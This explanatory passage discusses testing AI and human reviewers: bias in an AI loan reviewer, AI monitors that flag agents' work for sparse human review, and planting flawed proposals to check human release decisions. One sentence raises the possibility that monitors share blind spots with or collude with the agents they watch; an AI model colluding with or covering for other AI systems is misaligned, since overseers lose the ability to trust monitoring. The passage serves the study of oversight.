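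Such a test is much easier with an AI than with a person. The bank can give the model the same files with and without the sentence about profit as many times as it likes, while an officer would remember the files. The researcher So estimates that rerunning his entire main experiment would cost about $123. But an employer can also bias all of an AI reviewer's decisions at once by changing one sentence, whereas to bias human reviewers it has to use targets and managers, so other people would know. The bank should therefore keep a record of the AI's instructions and have someone outside the business unit approve changes to them.

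AI companies already rely heavily on AI reviewers to monitor their AI agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors may share blind spots with the agents they monitor, or even collude with them. Researchers have planted failures to test the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers.

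Companies still reserve some decisions for humans, such as whether to release a model. In one proposed test of how well humans make these decisions, someone would plant flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit, and the company would report how many its staff rejected. The test could reveal an executive who is too keen to launch or a reviewer who is too tired to read, as long as the executive doesn't choose the flawed proposals.
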